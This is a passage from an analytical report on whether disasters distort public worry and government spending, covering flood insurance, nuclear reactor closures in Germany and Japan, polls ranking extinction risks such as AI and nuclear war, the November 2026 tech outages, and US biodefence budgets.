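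Too few people may have been insured beforehand. If so, the temporary rise was an improvement, and the mistake was letting the policies lapse. Gallagher leaned towards this view but noted that most owners pay 30 to 40 percent more than their expected damage, so some people have good reason to drop out.

### Buying because the government requires it

Later studies found a shorter effect. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, studied places where flood insurance is voluntary. A flood disaster declaration raised take-up by 7 percent the following year, but the effect was gone after five years, and sooner in inland states. The increase was substantially larger when there had also been a flood the year before.

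Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, gave a less psychological explanation for the rise in flood insurance purchases after hurricanes. American households that accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance. In the Atlantic and Gulf states between 2001 and 2010, a hurricane raised purchases by 7.2 percent, and the effect was gone within three years. Without the policies that the aid rule required, the increase was only 1.5 percent. On those figures, the rule accounted for nearly four fifths of the increase.

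That is a serious problem for anyone who treats insurance sales as a measure of fear. It also affects Choi and colleagues' finding that owners respond more when a disaster hits their main home than when it hits another property. They interpret this as a sign that a disaster at the main home is more salient, but federal repair grants go only to main homes, so the aid rule could also explain the difference.

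The rule can't explain Gallagher's television result, because those households lived outside the disaster counties and could not get the aid. Oddly, they increased their purchases by 3 percent, while Kousky found a voluntary rise of only 1.5 percent in places a hurricane had hit. The studies covered different regions and years, which may explain the difference. There is probably a voluntary reaction, but one much smaller than 9 percent.

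### Firms near a hurricane

Managers also react to nearby disasters, even though they have more at stake than most households and better access to advice. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?*, studied American firms near, but outside, an area that a hurricane had devastated. For a time, these firms increased their cash holdings by about 1 percent of total assets compared with firms farther away, and wrote more about hurricane risk in their financial reports.

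Cash lets a firm keep paying its bills if a storm interrupts business. But a hurricane in the next county does little to change how often hurricanes will strike this one, and managers could have looked up the long record of storms at any time. The return to normal is also hard to explain if managers had learned something lasting.

A nearby hurricane could still affect a firm by damaging its suppliers or making insurance more expensive, so Dessaint and Matray also looked at American firms in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. These firms held more cash too, though a distant earthquake could hardly have damaged them and revealed almost nothing about faults in the United States. Shareholders also valued the extra cash less, which suggests that they thought it was unnecessary. This is better evidence of overreaction than the driving studies because the real risk barely changed.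 However, the cost was small, and nobody knows whether managers would react the same way to a risk without a long record.

### Closing reactors in Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline almost immediately and decided by May to close all of them by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020) used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data including electricity demand, fuel prices and weather, to predict how much each power plant would produce with and without the closures. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear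 Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the death toll as 1,100 a year.

The published version by Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. This large revision shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The deaths are also statistical, so nobody can identify a person killed by a particular coal plant. Deschenes (2022) acknowledges this in *Out of phase* when explaining why the public worries less about these deaths. In 2015, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

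Another objection is that Fukushima was not the only cause of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Around 2000, an earlier government had agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s, then returned to something close to the old plan after Fukushima. The reversal counts as a reaction to the accident because the extension was official policy at the time, though it can be seen either as panic or as a return to the earlier plan after a brief change.

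The benefits of closing reactors are hard to measure, but a rough calculation shows how deadly an accident would have to be to justify the closures. The higher of the two accident rates that Bizet and Lévêque compared is one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 had a combined 0.1 percent chance of a major accident each year. To outweigh 1,100 pollution deaths a year, such an accident would have to kill 1.1 million people. At the engineers' lower rate, it would have to kill 110 million, more than the population of Germany.

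Even if the pollution estimate is ten times too high, an accident would have to kill 110,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they cause. Someone might reasonably think a death from radiation is worse than one from coal smoke, since people have less control over it and an accident can empty whole towns. But if an accident killed 10,000 people, closing the ten reactors would prevent an average of ten radiation deaths a year, so with the original pollution estimate, each would have to count as 110 times as bad as a death from coal smoke to justify the closures. Fukushima justified a higher estimate of accident risk, but this calculation already uses a rate 100 times the engineers' figure. Measured in lives, closing working reactors while coal plants kept running was an overreaction.

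### Saving electricity in Japan

Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and had to replace the power or do without it. According to Jarvis and colleagues, a 2019 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. At the same rate nationwide, the total would be about 4,600.

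He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied heat instead of cold. The government asked people to save electricity and set different targets for different regions and times, so they could compare deaths under stricter and looser targets. Deaths rose significantly, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives their estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015.

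Both figures exceed the death toll from radiation. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, and the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. Fukushima prefecture has recorded roughly 2,300 further deaths from the hardships of evacuation and displacement after the disaster. Many of those also resulted from precautions, since moving frail people out of hospitals and care homes can kill them.

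The two estimated death tolls call for caution, and adding them together would be unwise. The earthquake and tsunami disrupted much else in Japan, and regions short of electricity may have differed from others in ways that also affected deaths. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised electricity bills. The studies disagree somewhat about the mechanism too. He and Tanaka found that incentives other than money explain most of the drop in electricity use, so prices explain less of it, at least in the settings they studied.

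A precaution that kills more people than the accident that prompted it can still be right if it prevents something worse, so Japan's nuclear shutdown should be judged against the accidents it may have prevented. Japan had about 50 reactors left, and three of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's four estimates for 2011 range from 4.4 to 19.5 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, or between 0.02 and 0.1 core melts a year in Japan. Using He and Tanaka's estimate of deaths from the shutdown, it would have saved lives on balance only if a core melt killed at least 79,000 people at the higher accident rate, or 350,000 at the lower one. If only the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attributed to cold are counted, the threshold could be as low as 12,000. An accident upwind of Tokyo might conceivably kill that many people.

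Japan also had better grounds than Germany for closing reactors. Its other plants had the same weak regulator and several stood on coasts exposed to tsunamis, so stopping them for inspection was defensible. Much of the harm may have come from how the government saved electricity. It could have urged old people to keep their air conditioning on.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "established" means the reaction clearly exceeded what the evidence from the disaster justified, "disputed" means researchers disagree or the answer depends on a contested estimate, and "not shown" means the data fit a reasonable response about as well as an excessive one.

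| Case | Size | Duration | Overreaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US driving after 11 September 2001 | 353 to 1,018 extra road deaths in three months; 1,595 in a year | About a year for deaths | Disputed; stress and airport delays may explain part of it |
| Spanish train travel after the 2004 bombings | Fewer train journeys, no extra road deaths | Two months | Not shown |
| London travel after the 2005 bombings | 7.1% fewer underground journeys; 214 extra cycling casualties | At least 36 weeks for travel | Not shown for the first weeks; more likely later |
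| US flood insurance in flooded places | 7–9% more policies, much of it possibly due to the aid rule | Three to nine years | Disputed; the lapse may be the larger mistake |
| US flood insurance in the same television market | About 3% more policies | Five to six years | Disputed; the floods were often barely relevant, but cover may have been too low |
| Cash held by US firms near hurricanes | About 1% of total assets | Temporary | Established |
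| German reactor closures | €3–8 billion a year, mostly from pollution deaths | At least to 2019 | Established in expected deaths; the size is disputed |
| Japanese reactor closures and energy saving | 7,710 heat deaths a year; at least 1,280 cold deaths in 21 cities | 2011–2015 for heat; 2011–2014 for cold | Disputed |

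## Whether public attention moves from one risk to another

The driving, insurance and reactor studies each cover a single danger, so they can't show whether people became less worried about other dangers. An office comparing AI, pandemics and nuclear war also needs to know this, because an Ebola outbreak could reduce concern about AI and nuclear war or leave it unchanged.

A disaster can distort a fixed budget whether or not worry about other risks falls. Suppose a board rates its worry about each risk from 0 to 10 and splits $100 million in proportion. Before an outbreak, it rates biological risk 5 and AI and nuclear risk 6 each, so biology gets about $29 million and the others about $35 million each. After the outbreak, the biological rating rises to 8 and the others stay at 6. Biology now gets $40 million and the others $30 million each, so nuclear work has lost about $5 million even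 though the board is as worried about nuclear war as before. If the AI and nuclear ratings had also fallen to 5, each would have lost about $2 million more.

A disaster therefore distorts priorities more if it also makes people worry less about other risks, but a fixed budget can be misallocated even if that worry doesn't fall. The drop in worry matters more for public opinion, because voters can demand action on one more risk without giving up their demands on the others, unless they can only care about a limited number at once.

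### Worry and attention during COVID-19

According to the finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when money worries apparently displaced concern about climate change and more people doubted that it was real or serious. According to the finite-pool-of-attention hypothesis, attention is limited in the same way. Attention can fall without worry falling, since someone can stop reading about climate change for months and still find it frightening when a pollster asks.

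COVID-19 was a good test of the hypothesis because it gave most of the world a large new worry within weeks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China by asking people how much attention they paid to various threats and how much they worried about them, and by tracking Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. A large American survey that followed people over time gave the same result. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, only partly because people thought the threats were related. Weber was one of the researchers, so hostility to the hypothesis is unlikely to explain the result.

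In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. In June 2020, three months into lockdown, 55 percent called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

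Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell 56 percent, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Extra tweets containing "covid" explain little of this drop. They were only 1.5 percent of the total, so if the number of climate tweets had stayed the same, adding them would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143 percent.

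The survey has weaknesses. A third of the original participants did not answer the second time, and asking how serious a problem is does not quite measure worry. School strikes and the Australian wildfires may have raised concern while COVID-19 lowered it, although people who had heard of these events did not change their views significantly more than others. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, a newer concern such as AI might be easier to displace.

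Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths, from year to year and day to day. The number fell even though more people were using Twitter and American wildfires burned a larger area. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger as cases and deaths rose, which Smirnov and Hsieh took as further evidence of a finite pool of worry.

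Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by what the researchers measured:

| Study | Measure | Change during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Sisco and colleagues | Worry about climate change that people reported | No fall |
| Evensen and colleagues | Ratings of how serious climate change is | Almost none |
| Sisco and colleagues | Attention to climate change | Fell |
| Evensen and colleagues | Share of British tweets | Fell by 56% |
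| Smirnov and Hsieh | Number of climate tweets | Fell as cases and deaths rose |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | Fear and anger in climate tweets | Fell as cases and deaths rose |

Only the last row is hard to reconcile with the surveys. But the emotion in tweets about the climate depends partly on who is still tweeting about it. Suppose 100 people tweet about the climate, 60 of them fearfully. If 30 of the fearful ones switch to tweeting about COVID-19, the fearful share drops from 60 percent to 43 percent, although all 100 people may be as afraid of climate change as before. A survey that follows the same people avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about worry.

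The lost attention may still do harm. An official who remains worried about nuclear war but spends every meeting on Ebola will get little done about nuclear war. An office should therefore record how much time it spends on each risk, as well as how worried its members are.

### Do warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics of warnings about AI catastrophe similarly argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while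 others read about its present harms or its benefits.

The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe in any case. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too.

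The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But participants read a few headlines in a survey, which is very different from months of news coverage. They could express concern about every risk without having to choose between them, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with one bill to put before parliament has to choose. The experiments also compared one kind of AI risk with another, so they can't show whether alarm about AI reduces concern about pandemics.

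### How attention builds

People often learn about a disaster from others who have already decided which parts of it matter. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this to a stereo receiver, which can make a signal louder or quieter and filter out parts of it. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends act as "amplification stations". Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a new version. Amplification can happen as information spreads and again as society responds, for example through protests, new regulations or lost sales.

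Experts can be the first to filter which risks get attention. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, the public was anxious about chemicals in food and water. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard from the start about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air.

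Society can also dampen concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers that aroused little public interest. Concern about one risk can also spread to others. They thought the accident at Three Mile Island might have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, whereas if people had a finite pool of worry, they should have become less worried about those risks.

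They also rejected the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one, because public reactions have real consequences. Lost trust and ruined businesses belong in an estimate of an accident's severity, but alarm alone does not make another reactor accident more likely.

Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described a more specific process, the availability cascade, in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People hear others express a belief, find it more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it themselves. Some repeat it because they assume the others know something, and some only to avoid looking callous or foolish. Activists and companies can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a striking case. Kuran and Sunstein were mostly worried about bad regulation, but accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real but neglected problem.

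A cascade can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose six officials say in turn whether a pandemic has become more likely. Each has read a separate briefing that has a two in three chance of being right, and each initially considers yes and no equally likely. The first two briefings point to yes, so the first two officials say yes. The third official's briefing points to no, but the first two answers outweigh it, so this official also says yes. The other three do the same, whatever their briefings indicate. Six independent briefings pointing to yes would justify more than 98 percent confidence, but these six answers reflect only the first two briefings, which justify 80 percent.

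A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts an issue on the public and political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event to argue for a policy. For example, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped Congress pass an oil pollution law the next year, after long disagreement. The pandemic treaty is in a similar position now, because negotiators had already done much of the work before the Ebola outbreak. Legislatures have limited time for hearings and votes, so a focusing event can delay work on another risk even if people are as worried about that risk as before.

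### Polls that rank the threats

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans this question. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) instead asked 1,452 Britons to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. In April 2023, YouGov also asked Americans how concerned they were about each of several causes. The table shows the percentage who chose or named each cause, or were at least somewhat concerned about it.

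| Poll | Question | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2016 | Choose up to three | 38 | 31 | 27 | 5 |
| YouGov, Britain, January 2022 | Choose up to three | 43 | 42 | 30 | about 7 |
| YouGov, Britain, after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Choose up to three | 61 | 41 | about 30 | about 7 |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Choose up to three | 55 | 38 | 29 | 17 |
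| YouGov, United States, August 2025 | Choose up to three | 55 | 34 | 26 | 16 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Name three | 42 | 58 | 37 | 9 |
| YouGov, United States, April 2023 | Concern about each | 66 | 52 | 53 | 46 |

Measured concern about AI depends heavily on how the question is worded, so a funder can find one poll to show that the public cares about AI and another to show that it doesn't. In 2023, nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI could end humanity, but only about one in six Britons put it among the three most likely causes of human extinction. When Elsey and Moss asked without giving a list, 9 percent named AI. They suggested that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. More people named climate change without a list than with one, partly because nearly everyone gave three answers, while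 people using YouGov's list chose about two on average.

The invasion of Ukraine is the clearest test of whether worry about one of these risks displaces the others. Between January 2022 and the first weeks of the war, the share of Britons who picked nuclear war in a poll rose by 18 points, and no other cause changed much. The poll allowed only three answers, which could have forced other causes down, but many people had given fewer than three and could add one. Support for government planning for nuclear war also rose by eight points, to 87 percent, while support for other plans did not. Some of the increased worry was surely justified, because a nuclear power had started a major war and was making threats. The poll can't show how much, because it asked people to pick causes rather than estimate probabilities.

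The next change looks more like attention shifting within a finite pool. By 2023, AI had gained 10 points, while nuclear war, climate change and pandemics had lost about 10 between them. Nuclear war accounted for six of those lost points, but its share may have fallen simply because the shock of the invasion was fading. YouGov also asked about each kind of government planning separately, so people could support as many as they liked. Support for planning against AI threats rose by 20 points in a year, to 64 percent, while support for nuclear planning stood at 88 percent, about the same as just after the invasion.

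The 2026 polls mostly cover AI alone. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Neither figure can be compared with the 46 percent from 2023, because the questions were different. Americans were also still worried about nuclear weapons. In July, YouGov (2026) found that 85 percent were concerned about North Korea having them and 82 percent about Iran.

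The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, has put the same open question to samples of 300 Americans since 2022. It asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share naming AI or something similar was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The latest rise is probably real, but with samples this small it could be anything from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents involving "rogue" AI caused the rise, though it had no survey from just before the summer to separate their effects.

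The format of this question also causes displacement, because if everyone lists three events, AI can gain a place only when something else loses one. Commenters on an earlier post by the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that people can know about AI risk and still consider other risks more likely, and that two people with the same top three may disagree greatly about the probabilities. In expert surveys, respondents usually estimate the probabilities directly.

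A frightening belief may have little effect on people's priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 American voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2 percent did both. Most of those who named AI apparently had other reasons, such as jobs. The title is a little unfair, since a voter may care about extinction but consider two other problems more urgent or easier for a politician to fix.

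### What makes AI vivid without a disaster

The share of Britons choosing AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, although no AI catastrophe happened in that time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in May 2023 prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2023 poll came after both, so it can't separate their effects. The share expecting human extinction in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten, so people had not become more pessimistic overall.

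Films are a less convincing explanation for the rise. Tversky and Kahneman thought a film could make an event seem more likely, but in 2016, after decades of films about murderous machines, only 5 percent of Britons chose AI. Those films may have told a story that people found believable only after talking to a capable machine. However, when YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what came to mind first about AI, 17 percent thought of an apocalypse, while 52 percent thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society.

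Using AI may make its dangers easier to imagine. In YouGov's April 2023 survey of Americans, 63 percent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the more frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Age may explain some of the difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI.

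Familiar harms also seem to hold people's interest better than extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI grows when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. This may be useful to campaigners, but funders should be wary of it, because public concern about AI and jobs is not evidence of how likely loss of control is.

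Who passes on the message matters too. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had access to the same AI systems and lived through the same incidents, so these can't fully explain the difference. The difference looks more like social amplification, with each group hearing about AI from different people, although attitudes to technology companies may have changed for other reasons.

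### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA's outage led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The NSA's network went down during routine maintenance.

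AI still became a large part of the story. On 18 November, Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the disruptions had set off panic buying. A reader who saw only that headline could reasonably assume that AI had caused the disruptions. A week later, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) added a breach of an unclassified CIA computer system to an updated version of the Associated Press article. The breach was a real cyberattack but a separate event, and listing it with the outages makes them all look more sinister.

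The NSA outage has an indirect link to AI. AI tools had recently found serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. A rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, pointed to this patching when discussing the outage and said that some systems had failed to restart properly.

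Whether seven outages in seven days are too many for a coincidence depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently and average one a week, the chance that a given calendar year contains a week with seven or more is about 0.4 percent. If they average three a week, the chance is about 83 percent. Once journalists are looking for a pattern, they may report small failures that they would normally ignore, such as Marriott's login problems. An analyst would have to count outages in ordinary weeks the same way before treating this week as unusual.

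The outages are therefore weak evidence about the risk of AI catastrophe, and they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would escape human control. They are better evidence that AI can find security flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. An office that funds protection for hospitals or power grids could reasonably spend more on testing urgent fixes before installing them, even if it doesn't change its estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

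## Where the money for AI, biological and nuclear risk goes

After Russia invaded Ukraine, far more Britons named nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction, but polls can't show whether anyone spent more on preventing one. Spending records can. An office can check its own budget for the influence of recent disasters in the same way as a government's:

1. Define what counts as spending on the risk, and keep the definition fixed.
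2. List the amount for each year, starting well before the disaster.
3. Mark the disasters on the list.
4. See whether the money started to move before or after each one.
5. See how much of any increase remained several years later.

Most of the difficulty in measuring biodefence spending comes from deciding what to count. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $6.69 billion for US civilian biodefence in the budget proposed for 2014. Of this, 88 percent was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease, and only $835 million was for biodefence alone. Either figure can be useful, but an analyst who switches between them when comparing years will find a large rise or fall in funding that didn't happen.

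### US biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) lists government spending on biodefence for each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The table combines its figures with those in the Center's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) and adds the civilian series from Sell and Watson. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

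| Fiscal year | All biodefence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation) | Civilian biodefence (Sell and Watson) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | |
| 2004 | 6.3 | |
| 2005 | 7.0 | |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 2008 | 6.5 (estimate) | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 6.8 (request) | 6.0 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 |
| 2011 | | 5.7 |
| 2012 | | 5.6 |
| 2013 | | 5.9 (estimate) |

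Spending nearly quadrupled in the first fiscal year after the anthrax letters and peaked in 2005 at $5.7 billion a year above its 2001 level. About 86 percent of that increase remained in 2007. Civilian spending was almost the same in 2013 as in 2006, but prices had risen by about 16 percent, so the money bought roughly 13 percent less.

The timing fits a reaction to the attacks, but the list starts too late to show whether spending was already rising. The 2001 figure already includes $175 million for the Postal Service, probably emergency money for dealing with the letters. Yearly totals also cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of September 11.

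The table leaves out Project BioShield, a programme that buys drugs and vaccines against such weapons, because its money arrived in three lumps meant to last several years. With BioShield included, civilian spending rises by 50 percent in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic. That rise is poor evidence of a response to the flu, because four fifths of it was a BioShield instalment that Congress had approved years earlier, and Sell and Watson excluded money that was only for pandemic flu.

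The records show that a disaster led to more spending, but not that the increase was too large. Five deaths would not justify an extra $5 billion a year if the anthrax letters were the worst that could happen, but the letters were also evidence that someone with access to anthrax was willing to use it. The government may also have been spending too little before. Much of the new money went to hospitals, laboratories and research that also help in natural epidemics, so less of it would be wasted even if the government overreacted. The government's choice of what to fund is easier to criticise, because by the Center's count, less than 2 percent of the spending since 2001 went to stopping states or terrorists from getting biological weapons.

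### Ebola, COVID-19 and the $88.2 billion request

Later epidemics had a different effect, because most of the money came as one-off emergency funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) separates such funding from the core budget of the CDC, the main US public health agency. The core budget stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, a period that included the West African Ebola epidemic and the first year and a half of COVID-19. For Ebola, Congress voted about $5.4 billion in emergency money for several agencies in December 2014.

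Congress raised the CDC's core budget in 2022 and 2023 and has kept it roughly flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. But US prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so $9.2 billion now buys about what $7.7 billion bought then. Adjusted for inflation, the core budget is about the same as it was before the COVID-19 pandemic.

In March 2022 President Biden requested far more, $88.2 billion over five years, to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress did not approve it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) assigns $81.7 billion of the request to health agencies and $6.5 billion to the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The request averaged $17.6 billion a year, compared with $12.1 billion for all ordinary biodefence spending in fiscal 2022.

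The December 2022 spending bill had no major new money for pandemic preparedness, only increases for things like data systems and hospital readiness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). For fiscal 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services asked for $20 billion for preparedness. The package Congress considered in March 2024 added $15 million for the national stockpile of drugs and supplies but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money (Axios, 2024).

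The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the CDC's core funding by about 40 percent, to $5.5 billion, although some of that drop comes from moving programmes to other agencies. It would also give the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the stockpile, $3.3 billion, or $355 million less than in 2026, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The budget of ASPR's research arm, BARDA, would fall by 38 percent, from $1,050 million to $654 million. However, a line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would rise from $10 million to $327 million, so the fall at BARDA may be at least partly a relabelling. ASPR separately lists a proposal to eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, which is harder to explain as relabelling.

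The president's request was already public when Congo declared the outbreak, so none of this was a response to it. In June, during the outbreak, the health finance association HFMA reported that a House bill would cut the hospital programme from nearly $300 million to $70 million.

Meanwhile, the US government was paying to fight the outbreak itself. *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress* (Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the White House planned to ask for $800 million for humanitarian work, including a quarantine centre in Kenya for exposed Americans, and $500 million for global health security. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (KFF, 2026) concluded that response funding came at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks, although the government had dismantled USAID and the consequences of that were unknown.

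In July, federal health agencies estimated that preparing for future emergencies would cost $53.5 billion over three years. They would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026). Agencies have a reason to overstate their needs, but even half of the $33.5 billion difference would be more than ten times the Ebola request.

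### Testing "panic and neglect"

Public health experts often describe epidemic spending as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an emergency and lose interest afterwards. When Congress dropped $15 billion of COVID-19 funding in March 2022, The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'* reported fears of another "cycle of under-preparedness".

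The account is right that emergency money arrives after the disaster and then runs out, but it is wrong about total biodefence spending after 2001. In 2006 that spending was still about five times its old level, and it did not fall much in the following years. But a steady total can hide neglect of particular programmes. The proposed 2014 budget had 30 percent less for state and local preparedness than in 2002, and 46 percent less for hospital preparedness than in 2006. These grants help pay for planning and staff, which health departments can't stockpile.

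Spending can also fall for reasons other than neglect. Building a stockpile costs more than maintaining one, so a sensible government would spend less once the stockpile was complete. The Office of Management and Budget partly attributed a proposed $782 million drop in 2023 to the timing of stockpile contracts and the end of the Omicron wave. To show neglect, an analyst would have to find that the country had become less able to handle an epidemic.

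The cuts proposed in 2026 seem to come from a wider effort to shrink and reorganise the health agencies. Forgetting is an especially poor explanation for them, because officials had lived through COVID-19 six years earlier and the House bill came out during a large Ebola outbreak. In February, an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) complained that leaders of the National Institutes of Health had dropped biodefence and pandemic preparedness as one of the agency's three main priorities.

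### Why voters reward relief

Politicians may also neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning (in 2008 prices).

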